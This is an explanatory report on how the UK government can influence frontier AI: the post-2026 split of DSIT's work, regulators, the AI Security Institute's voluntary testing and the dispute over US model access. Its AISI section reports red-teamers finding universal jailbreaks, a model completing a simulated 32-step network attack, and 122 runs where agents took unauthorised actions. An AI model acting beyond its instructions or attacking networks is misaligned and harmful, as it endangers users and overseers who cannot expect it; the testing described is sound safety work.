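# How the UK government can influence frontier AI: departments, regulators and the case for a coordinated approach

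## What is frontier AI, and what counts as a government lever over it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American, make these systems. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The United Kingdom has no law aimed at these companies and no dedicated AI regulator. It does have ministers, sector regulators, security agencies, a public budget and a testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), and each gives the state some influence over what the companies do. A lever is any means by which a public body can change what an AI developer or user does, such as an Act of Parliament, a research grant or a phone call from the Prime Minister to a chief executive.

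### A moving definition

For the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, officials defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many different kinds of task and are at least as able as "today's most advanced models". *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) sets out this definition. The paper is a response to a public consultation by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on AI until the government abolished it in July 2026. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, it shifts as models improve, and a model from the 2023 frontier is well behind the frontier in 2026.

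Today's frontier systems are foundation models, which learn from very large amounts of data and can be adapted by other firms to many purposes. DSIT classes a model with superhuman ability at a few tasks in, say, biology as "highly capable narrow AI", which falls outside the definition of frontier AI however dangerous it might be. Agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) overlaps with frontier AI, because developers often build agents by giving a frontier model tools such as a web browser.

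A relative definition is good enough for a summit but awkward in a statute, because a company has to know in advance whether a duty covers it. DSIT's answer in 2024 was a threshold that officials could adjust, which used the computing power spent on training and the model's scores on tests in risky areas as proxies for capability. DSIT thought that the two together predicted capability "reasonably well" for the time being. Parliament has not enacted any such threshold, and the problem has returned with the 2026 proposals for incident reporting. Their success depends partly on what counts as "frontier", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

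### Mostly made elsewhere

Firms in the United States and China lead most frontier AI development, which shapes every option the UK government has. London is a partial exception, although Google DeepMind, which is based there, has an American parent company. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Matt Clifford wrote at the Secretary of State's request, lists Google DeepMind's London headquarters along with significant offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta in the city.

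Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described the resulting dependence in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026. He said companies outside the country were developing much of the technology that would shape Britain's economy, public services and security, and called this a question of "democratic power" as well as national security (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Britain's access to frontier models is a recent example of this dependence. In August, Narayan told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, a claim repeated in IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But the Trump administration had for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Narayan also announced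 in October that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The value of the London offices is harder to judge. They give ministers people to talk to and a pool of expert staff to recruit from, and British law covers what the companies do in Britain. Clifford argued in the Action Plan that Britain should be the best state partner for frontier developers, because a country with a stake in the industry has some influence over the technology's values, safety and governance. That is plausible, but the government also depends on the companies. A company can put its next research office in another city, so a government that badly wants to keep it has a reason to be lenient.

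### From chips to incidents

Frontier models are trained on specialised chips in data centres. The government can influence where and how quickly data centres are built through planning permission and electricity supply, and the Action Plan proposed "AI Growth Zones" with faster approvals for both. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in November 2026, would also bring data centres under cyber security rules. These measures do not extend to data centres overseas.

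The next stage is training, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. Data protection law covers the use of personal data at this stage, but no British law requires a developer to announce a large training run or ask permission for one. This is a gap because, as DSIT pointed out in 2024, developers do not always know what a model can do until someone tests it.

Britain's position is most unusual in testing before release, because AISI examines models that the public has not yet seen. It does so by agreement with the companies, and they need no government approval to release a model. In October, Narayan told developers that if they could not adequately control the risks, "do not release the system", but this was a plea, as he had no general power to stop them.

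Once a model is in use, British equality, data protection, consumer, financial and medical rules all apply to someone. Fewer rules apply after an incident. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations such as energy and water suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, complained to ITPro that the further reporting duties under discussion in October might also fall only on the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, and not on the AI companies.

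### Development and use

A lever over development changes how a company builds, tests or releases a model, while a lever over use changes what a bank, hospital, employer or member of the public does with it afterwards. DSIT called the companies that build models developers, and those who use them deployers and end users. Most British law applies only to deployers and end users.

DSIT illustrated the effect with an invented case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The company built the tool on a foundation model that a developer abroad had trained on biased employment records. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. Equality law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it knows least about the fault and can do least to fix it. The software company may also be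 liable in limited circumstances. The foreign developer could have found the bias, but is very hard to hold liable.

Still, there is a sensible reason to regulate use: the danger of a general-purpose tool depends on what it is used for. The government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation compared a chatbot that summarises a long article with the same chatbot giving medical advice. A rule strict enough for medical advice would be absurd for summaries. A medical regulator also knows far more about medicine than any AI regulator would.

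The reasoning is weaker for frontier AI, as DSIT conceded in 2024. A flaw in one model can affect healthcare and recruitment at the same time, so no single regulator sees the whole problem, and the organisations that deploy the model may be unable to detect the flaw. DSIT concluded that the developers of highly capable general-purpose systems faced "the least clear legal responsibilities" while their systems presented some of the greatest potential risk.

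There are exceptions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can act against any organisation within its jurisdiction that mishandles personal data. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds that competition and consumer law apply to both developers and deployers. The medicines regulator can have an unsafe medical device taken off the market, whether or not it uses AI. But each of these powers covers a particular harm, and a developer can comply with all of them and still release a model that is good at helping people attack computer networks.

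### Seven kinds of lever

The means available to the British state fall into seven kinds.

- Legal command: the state requires or forbids something. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a power to bring unregulated chatbots under statutory requirements, as a minister told the Commons in May in an exchange carried by Westminster Brief.
- Control of ownership: under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a takeover, or attach conditions to it, on national security grounds.
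- Money: the 2026 Budget package included £60 million for a fund that backs British AI firms, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*.
- Purchasing: the same package had another £60 million to support contracts for AI in areas including the National Health Service.
- Negotiated access: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let AISI examine models before release, under voluntary agreements.
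- Information: on 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had AISI publish the letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks.
- Diplomacy: Britain takes on the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

Only legal command and control of ownership work on a company that does not want to cooperate, and both need the authority of an Act of Parliament. The other five depend on persuasion, payment or goodwill, so the company or its home government can end the cooperation. These levers can still be useful. AISI's access has given Britain an early look at models that no statute would have given it.

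### How the British state is put together

A department is a ministry whose civil servants work under a secretary of state, the senior minister who sits in the cabinet and answers to Parliament for the department's work. Junior ministers take on parts of the job, as Narayan did in DSIT. Acts of Parliament mostly give powers to "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one, so a Prime Minister can close a department and move its work without asking Parliament to grant the powers again.

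The Cabinet Office has traditionally supported the Prime Minister and kept other departments to a common policy. In July 2026 its core functions moved into a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Departments do much of their bargaining in cabinet committees, small groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. Burnham announced an AI committee, with himself as chair, in the Prime Minister's Office news release *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026).

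Ministers have less direct control over independent regulators. Parliament sets these regulators' duties and powers in legislation. Ministers usually appoint their leaders and may give strategic guidance, but they do not decide individual cases. So an AI minister who dislikes what a chatbot is doing cannot order Ofcom, the communications regulator, to fine its maker. Many regulators are arm's-length bodies, which ministers sponsor but do not run day to day. This broader class also includes UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research.

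Select committees are groups of MPs, peers or both who question ministers, take evidence and publish reports. They can embarrass a government but cannot instruct it, so ministers were free to decline when the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September 2026. Burnham made his November announcements before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees.

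Ministers need legal authority to compel anyone. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765) the court held that a secretary of state's warrant did not entitle his messengers to break into a writer's house and take his papers, because no law authorised it. Ministers may do what any other organisation may do, such as speak, spend, buy and sign agreements. They also keep some of the Crown's historic powers, such as those over treaties and the armed forces, but they cannot use these to create new duties for a company. To make a developer hand over a model for testing or delay a release, they need a power in an Act or in regulations made under one. This is why the November release says that the Prime Minister "has asked" the AI companies to be transparent and "is offering" them AISI's expertise.

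### The 2023 white paper and what is left of it

A white paper is a formal statement of government policy, and often the last step before a bill. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published on 29 March that year, was a case for doing without a bill, at least at first. It set five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields:

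- safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and resist attack;
- appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when an organisation uses AI and, so far as the risk warrants, how it reaches its results;
- fairness: it should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights;
- accountability and governance: somebody identifiable should answer for it;
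- contestability and redress: a person whom it harms should have a way to challenge the outcome.

Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator and kept the principles out of statute, arguing that rigid rules would hold back innovation and date quickly. They expected to introduce a legal duty for regulators to have "due regard" to the principles later, but only if monitoring showed a need for it. The UK government (2024) then issued guidance telling regulators that the principles were voluntary and that they had discretion over how to consider them.

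The government knew that leaving AI to the existing regulators would keep the patchwork of legal regimes that businesses had complained about. In February 2026, Computer Weekly counted at least 13 regulators with some AI remit. The government's remedy was a set of central functions to monitor risks, look for gaps and help regulators work together, and in 2024 DSIT added £10 million for regulators' skills and tools. The Institute for Government, a think tank, said in its 2023 explainer *Artificial intelligence* that it was not yet clear whether these activities would add up to a unit with enough capability and authority to coordinate the regulators.

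Labour has largely kept to the previous government's approach, as the law firm CMS observed in *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom* (2026). There is still no AI regulator and no comprehensive AI law. The principles remain outside statute, and the due-regard duty never took effect. Narayan restated the central idea in a written answer of February 2026, saying that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The policy predates the white paper. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* (2024), a University of Cambridge policy brief from ai@cam, traced broadly the same position to the National AI Strategy of 2021.

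But "the vast majority" allows for exceptions, and the 2023 position has weakened on frontier systems. In 2024, Sunak's ministers wrote that every country would eventually need some binding measures on the most capable systems. Labour promised a bill but has not produced it. In August 2026, Narayan told Reuters that regulation could follow if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, and in October he said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Polo replied that Narayan's announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

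The central functions have been the least stable. DSIT recruited the risk-monitoring team as its own staff, but DSIT ceased to exist in July 2026, so the job of coordinating a dozen or more regulators has passed to other parts of government.

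## Which parts of government are responsible for AI now?

Since July 2026, three departments have shared the work on AI that DSIT used to do. The Cabinet Office, together with the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), has AI strategy, the use of AI in public services, and AISI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) has science, innovation and most of the industrial side of AI. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) has online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's websites and shared digital systems. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works in both the Cabinet Office and BIST but does not head either department.

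### Who led on AI before

Theresa May's government set up Whitehall's first dedicated AI team, the Office for AI, in 2018. The business department and DCMS, which then covered digital policy, ran this small unit jointly. Rishi Sunak broke up the business department on 7 February 2023, according to Designing Buildings' *Department for Business and Trade*, and DSIT was one of the three departments he made from it. DSIT also took over digital policy from DCMS, which put both halves of the Office for AI's work under one secretary of state. A year later, DSIT absorbed the unit into its own AI policy staff. The Institute for Government is generally sceptical of such reorganisations, but thought DSIT's creation was a rare example with a clear logic behind it.

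Labour made DSIT bigger. In July 2024 Keir Starmer moved the Government Digital Service there from the Cabinet Office. Claire Penketh of BCS, the professional body for IT, notes that the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the public sector, moved with it. In June 2025 DSIT also took on responsibility for the cyber security of government and the wider public sector. Starmer (2025) told MPs in *Machinery of Government* that this would bring cyber expertise into the Government Digital Service. By then DSIT handled AI policy, AISI, research funding, online safety and much of the government's own technology.

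In October 2025, however, Starmer put the Cabinet Office in overall charge of one large project, a new digital identity scheme, and left DSIT to design and build it, as he explained in UK Parliament's *Machinery of Government* (2025).

### Why the government abolished DSIT

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and dismissed Liz Kendall, the last technology secretary, the same day. On 21 July Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, announced the new structure in a written statement. Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that the structure would take practical effect that day "where possible".

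The government explained the restructuring in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). It wanted DSIT's functions "to align with the Government's core economic and social agenda", and it argued that technology and innovation are not separate sectors of the economy because they are the foundation of all future industry, culture and public services. In an answer to the Lords reported by Computer Weekly, a minister similarly said that science and AI affected every area of policy, and that the restructuring included "the elevation of AI" to the OPMC.

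The reorganisation reflects two different ideas. One is that technology is part of everything, so it makes sense to put science beside business policy and online safety beside broadcasting. The other is that AI matters too much to leave to one department among many, so a central team should handle AI strategy. The first idea does not obviously justify a central team, which gathers work together instead of spreading it out. Both ideas may be right, but the government has not said much about how they fit together. The Institute for Government describes most of the reorganisation as a return to the position before DSIT, but the move of AI to the centre is new.

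### Where each function went

The fact sheet outlines these responsibilities. Two ministers' official pages, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* and *Baroness Lloyd of Effra CBE* (the minister for space, cyber and regulatory reform), give much of the detail.

| Function | Before July 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office and OPMC |
| AI adoption in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office and OPMC |
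| AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office and OPMC |
| AI policy, AI Growth Zones, public research computing, semiconductors | DSIT | BIST |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | BIST |
| Regulatory Innovation Office, technology standards | DSIT | BIST |
| Online safety and disinformation | DSIT | DCMS |
| Telecoms and radio spectrum | DSIT | DCMS |
| Government Digital Service | DSIT | DCMS |
| Government cyber security | DSIT | DCMS |
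| Digital identity policy | Cabinet Office | DCMS |
| Investment screening | Cabinet Office | BIST |

Some of these boundaries are hard to follow. "AI strategy" is in the Cabinet Office and "AI policy" is in BIST, and Narayan's page does not explain the difference. In practice, a frontier developer will mostly deal with the Cabinet Office about testing a model, and with BIST about building a data centre or selling AI to British industry. The Cabinet Office leads on getting civil servants to use AI, but for the technical work many of them will need the Government Digital Service, which is in DCMS.

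Responsibility for cyber security is also divided. Lloyd's DCMS portfolio includes national and government cyber security. But according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*, Narayan said in October that Dan Jarvis, the security minister in the Cabinet Office, would lead a cross-government programme to strengthen Britain's defences.

The government did not at first announce which departments would take over some of DSIT's smaller responsibilities. In the summer, Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported that nobody yet knew which department would sponsor the ICO. The sponsoring department handles a regulator's funding and relations with ministers.

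### What the Cabinet Office gave up

The government also wanted a smaller Cabinet Office, so it moved several teams out while bringing in responsibility for AI. The Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act, went to BIST. This partly reversed a 2023 change, when the Cabinet Office took over investment screening policy from the old business department. The Cabinet Office now has the government's best technical knowledge of frontier models, through AISI, while the officials who screen investments in AI companies work for another department.

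Digital identity policy moved to DCMS, nine months after Starmer had put the Cabinet Office in charge of it. Its scope had already shrunk because Burnham had scrapped the government's digital ID programme on his first day. The remaining moves had little to do with AI. For example, the equality office went to the housing department, and the Public Sector Fraud Authority went to the Department for Work and Pensions.

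The culture secretary probably inherited the technology secretary's legal office, although most of the AI work went elsewhere. The Privy Council (2026) recorded that Lisa Nandy took office on 21 July as Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and added "Culture, Media and Sport and Science, Innovation and Technology" in brackets after her title. The equivalent record for Jonathan Reynolds, the head of BIST, has "Business and Trade" in brackets. The brackets most likely refer to the existing legal offices, each of which can own property and sign contracts until a further order changes the arrangement. The practical effect is probably small, since most Acts give powers simply to "the Secretary of State".

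### The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet

The OPMC brings together the staff who work most directly for the Prime Minister and the cabinet. It consists of No 10, a new office in Manchester called No 10 North that works on regional growth, and the core teams of the Cabinet Office. Its AI Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy. Dame Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, leads the office, and Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, provides political leadership. As Markson noted, an Institute for Government commission recommended a merged office of this kind in 2024, though AI was not yet a reason for creating one.

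The Cabinet Office still exists as a department, also headed by Haigh, and keeps work such as government property and the management of the civil service. Official accounts differ on whether AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office or the OPMC. The fact sheet of 22 July says AISI is moving to the Cabinet Office, but a press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, says it is moving to the OPMC. The Cabinet Office website lists AISI among the department's own groups. The difference should not matter much from day to day because Haigh is in charge of both. However, the Institute for Government had already found it difficult to trace who is responsible for what in the Cabinet Office, and the conflicting accounts of AISI's position are a new example of that problem.

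### What the AI minister can decide

The three main ranks of British minister, from highest to lowest, are secretary of state, minister of state and parliamentary under-secretary. Labour's earlier AI ministers held the lowest rank, including Feryal Clark in 2024–25 and Narayan himself when he joined DSIT in September 2025 as Minister for AI and Online Safety. Burnham promoted Narayan to minister of state and invited him to attend cabinet, which no British AI minister had done before, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

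Narayan's job is also narrower than it was. It no longer covers online safety or the Intellectual Property Office, which advises on copyright. Sifted, a news site that covers start-ups, reported earlier criticism that he had too much to do. In the Cabinet Office he is now responsible for AI strategy, the AI Taskforce, AISI and public-sector adoption, and he shares responsibility for an AI Economics Institute with the Treasury. His longer list of responsibilities in BIST includes the functions in the table, robotics, AI for science, AI adoption across the economy, and Sovereign AI, the effort to give Britain AI capability that does not depend on foreign permission.

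A minister of state is normally in charge of a named set of subjects, while the head of the department keeps what the *List of Ministerial Responsibilities* (2025) calls "overall responsibility". Within his subjects, Narayan can set priorities for officials, approve plans, negotiate with companies and answer for the government in the Commons. He can also represent Britain abroad. In December he went to India for five days to meet ministers and investors, and the government announced four trials of British AI tools in Indian companies to coincide with his arrival (Cabinet Office, *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms*).

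Narayan can often use statutory powers too, although Acts of Parliament rarely mention ministers of state. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal accepted that officials may exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, and the same principle applies to junior ministers. Narayan could therefore sign a decision under one of Reynolds's powers, as long as Reynolds was content for him to do so.

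That condition is the main limit on the post. Reynolds or Haigh can take a decision back, and Narayan cannot reallocate his budget or staff on his own. He has no authority over Nandy, so he cannot settle how online safety law should treat chatbots. He also cannot commit the government to a bill, because that needs the agreement of other ministers and time in Parliament. When he spoke in October about learning from AI "near misses" (failures that almost caused harm), the Cabinet Office said only that the government would examine how to identify and report them. Someone well above Narayan's rank would have to decide to make companies report near misses.

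Attending cabinet helps him argue for such a decision, since he can put the case to the Prime Minister and the other departments in person. But he is not a full member, and Burnham also gets advice on AI from Lord Vallance, who chairs the AI Taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Reynolds, Nandy and Haigh to ask what the break-up of DSIT meant in practice, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*. She seems to have concluded that responsibility lies with those three.

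### The other departments

Several departments that were never part of DSIT also work on AI. The July fact sheet announced no change to the AI work of the Ministry of Defence (MoD), the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), the Home Office or the energy department. The housing department and the Treasury lost some work on local growth, but the housing department is still responsible for planning and the Treasury still controls spending. The Privy Council recorded the appointments of Ed Miliband as Foreign Secretary and John Healey as Chancellor of the Exchequer, who runs the Treasury.

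| Department | Part in AI | Main lever |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office and OPMC | AI strategy, public-sector adoption, AISI | Negotiated access to companies and their models |
| BIST | AI policy, science, industry | Investment screening |
| DCMS | Online safety, telecoms, government digital services | Online safety law, which Ofcom enforces |
| MoD | Military uses of AI | Defence contracts |
| FCDO | Relations with other governments | Diplomacy |
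| Home Office | Crime, policing, domestic security | Criminal law |
| Treasury | Public spending and tax | Money |
| Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | Electricity for data centres | Energy policy and consents |
| Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government | Planning for data centres in England | Planning rules and decisions |

The table includes the energy and housing departments because of data centres. BIST can designate an AI Growth Zone and find a willing investor, but it doesn't control planning rules or the price of electricity. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI pulled out of one of the first big Growth Zone projects, a campus with the British cloud company Nscale, earlier in 2026 and blamed regulation and energy costs. Narayan disputed that either was prohibitive.

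## What can the AI Security Institute do without legal powers?

AISI can test a frontier model, tell the developer about any problems, publish its findings and warn ministers, but it has no power to require access to a model, order a fix or delay a release. Almost everything it knows about unreleased models comes from companies that chose to give it access, and the events of September 2026 suggest that the White House can influence that choice.

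### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government created AISI's forerunner, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's public release, and gave it £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair that summer. By 12 September, when he gave evidence to the House of Lords, it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce (witness list, Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023).

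In November 2023, at the time of the AI Safety Summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute without an Act of Parliament. The institute began as a research organisation inside DSIT, with no authority over anyone outside government. Burnham moved it from DSIT to the centre of government in July 2026.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave AISI its present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to Dame Chi Onwurah's science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that "security" better described its focus on the misuse of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other DSIT programmes. He told it to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them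 openly, and he set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

Kyle also insisted, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that AISI's work "won't change". That is a little hard to reconcile with an explicit list of things it would no longer cover. But he kept one concern that the word "security" might have excluded. His letter cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI's warning to the Prime Minister in November 2026 was about this danger from the models themselves.

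### Staff and money

AISI has "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the official text of Narayan's October speech. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that they come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

AISI's budget is harder to pin down from official statements. The November release from the Prime Minister's Office announces £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, with no separate figure for AISI. The usual figure of about £66 million a year appears in an opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, along with a grant of £240 million in 2025. The two numbers are compatible if the grant covers three or four years, which would be normal for a government spending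 settlement.

An independent comparison implies a similar budget. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. AISI therefore seems to be the best-funded government body of its type, as it is commonly described. It is still small beside the companies whose models it examines, and many of its staff took a pay cut to join, according to the Mint column.

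### How a test works

AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the major developers. These agreements provide for access before deployment, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but they give AISI no legal right to access the next model.

The developer then provides access, usually by letting AISI's staff send requests to a model that stays on the company's own computers. Companies add safeguards to their models, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that block them. AISI learns more about what a model can do if it can test a version without these safeguards, because a refusal from the finished product may hide an ability that somebody else will later find a way to use.

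AISI then runs its evaluation, mostly on large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* sets out several areas of security risk in which the institute tests these models. To measure capability, staff give the model a problem in, say, biology or computer security and score the result. For agentic AI, they build a closed environment with simulated machines and let the system work through a long task. To test safeguards, specialists known as red-teamers act as attackers and try to persuade or trick the model into doing what its developer has forbidden.

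AISI tells the developer about the problems it finds. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies, a computer scientist at AISI, told The Star. The developer may then send a repaired version for AISI to test again. This private exchange is probably the most useful part of the process for the public, since it can remove a weakness before anyone outside can exploit it, but it is also the part outsiders can check least.

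Publication comes last, and AISI does not publish everything. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to the Mint column, and publishing a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would be dangerous. The Trends Report, first published in December 2025, combines results from two years of testing. DSIT presented it as evidence for decision makers and said it was not meant to recommend policies.

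The developer may refuse at any of these points. It can decline to sign an agreement, or sign one and withhold a particular model. It can offer only the guarded version, or allow too little time for a thorough test. If AISI finds a serious flaw, the developer can disagree about how serious it is and release the model anyway. No British law makes any of these refusals an offence.

AISI can test models without a developer's permission in two ways. It can download an open model, one whose developer has published the trained system for anyone to run, and test it however it likes. It can also use a closed model after release, as any customer can, subject to the model's safeguards and the company's terms of use. Neither method helps much with a closed model that only selected customers may use, and developers now restrict some of their most dangerous models in that way.

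### What the tests have found

The first Trends Report describes fast progress from a low base. Models succeeded at under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, an expert-level task of the kind that can require ten years' experience. AISI estimated that the length of some cyber tasks models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. These figures stop in October 2025, so they understate what models could do a year later.

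The findings on safeguards were more encouraging. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting round a model's safety rules that works across many questions. AISI's red-teamers needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours, roughly 40 times as long, in a later one. But every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, and in May 2026 The Star reported that there were still major safety gaps in every leading model, including Claude and Gemini.

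For a harder test, AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI counts the steps each agent completes, so researchers can distinguish an agent that fails immediately from one that nearly succeeds. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted release, had become the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed the attack.

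If three runs reached step 32 and the overall average was 22, the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps, which is more than halfway. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the agent was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that the model could take over a small, poorly defended network when told to, but weaker evidence that it could do the same to a bank with a competent security team.

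AISI's work in July 2026 found 122 runs in which agents took actions that nobody had authorised. This is a different problem from the one in the network test, where the agent attacks because the testers have instructed it to. An agent that oversteps its instructions is a worry even if its skills are modest, because its user has no reason to expect an attack. The rate of such behaviour cannot be calculated from this total alone, because it depends on how many runs there were and how much temptation the tasks contained. But the runs show that testers can observe the behaviour directly, without relying on a developer's account of it.

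### The dispute over access

The trouble over access began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic replied that it could not shut out only foreigners at such short notice, and disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. The order still cut off foreign access, and its wording seems to cover a tester employed by the British government.

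A minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI had used early access to Mythos and Fable to look for risks, and that few other bodies had seen the models so soon, according to the proceedings on Westminster Brief.

In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised this at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham replied in general terms about the risks and benefits of AI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier.

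AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then wrote to a parliamentary committee about the missing model, Mythos 5.1. In a passage quoted by The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he wrote that Anthropic "made clear" at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that AISI was in daily contact with its industry partners, including Anthropic. The letter, which is the firmest evidence in the dispute, confirms that AISI lacked the model, but the quoted passage does not explain why.

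A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately.

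Some such request probably existed, since anonymous sources in both governments described one, but its terms are much less certain. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the US official's claim that a review came first "with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested Astra before release only weeks earlier. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or the US had reviewed Astra first without causing AISI any difficulty. Nobody has connected the request to Mythos 5.1 on the record, although the timing makes a connection plausible.

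Some of the coverage claimed more than this evidence supports. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But a request from the White House doesn't show that the company refused, and de Zoete's letter concerned one model.

When Narayan announced the latest tests on 12 October, he said the government had worked with Washington and the companies "to retain access", including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. "Retain" was a careful choice, since ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg more bluntly called the outcome a reversal of US policy, in a report that NDTV Profit carried as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

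The only model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement therefore confirmed that AISI was testing new American models, but not that it had everything it had been missing. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

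### The letter to the Prime Minister

Seven weeks later, de Zoete and his fellow AISI director Nate Burnikell wrote to Burnham about where the technology was heading. This is the one form of influence AISI can use without a company's permission. The letter is dated 29 November, the day before Burnham appeared at the Liaison Committee (AI Security Institute, 2026).

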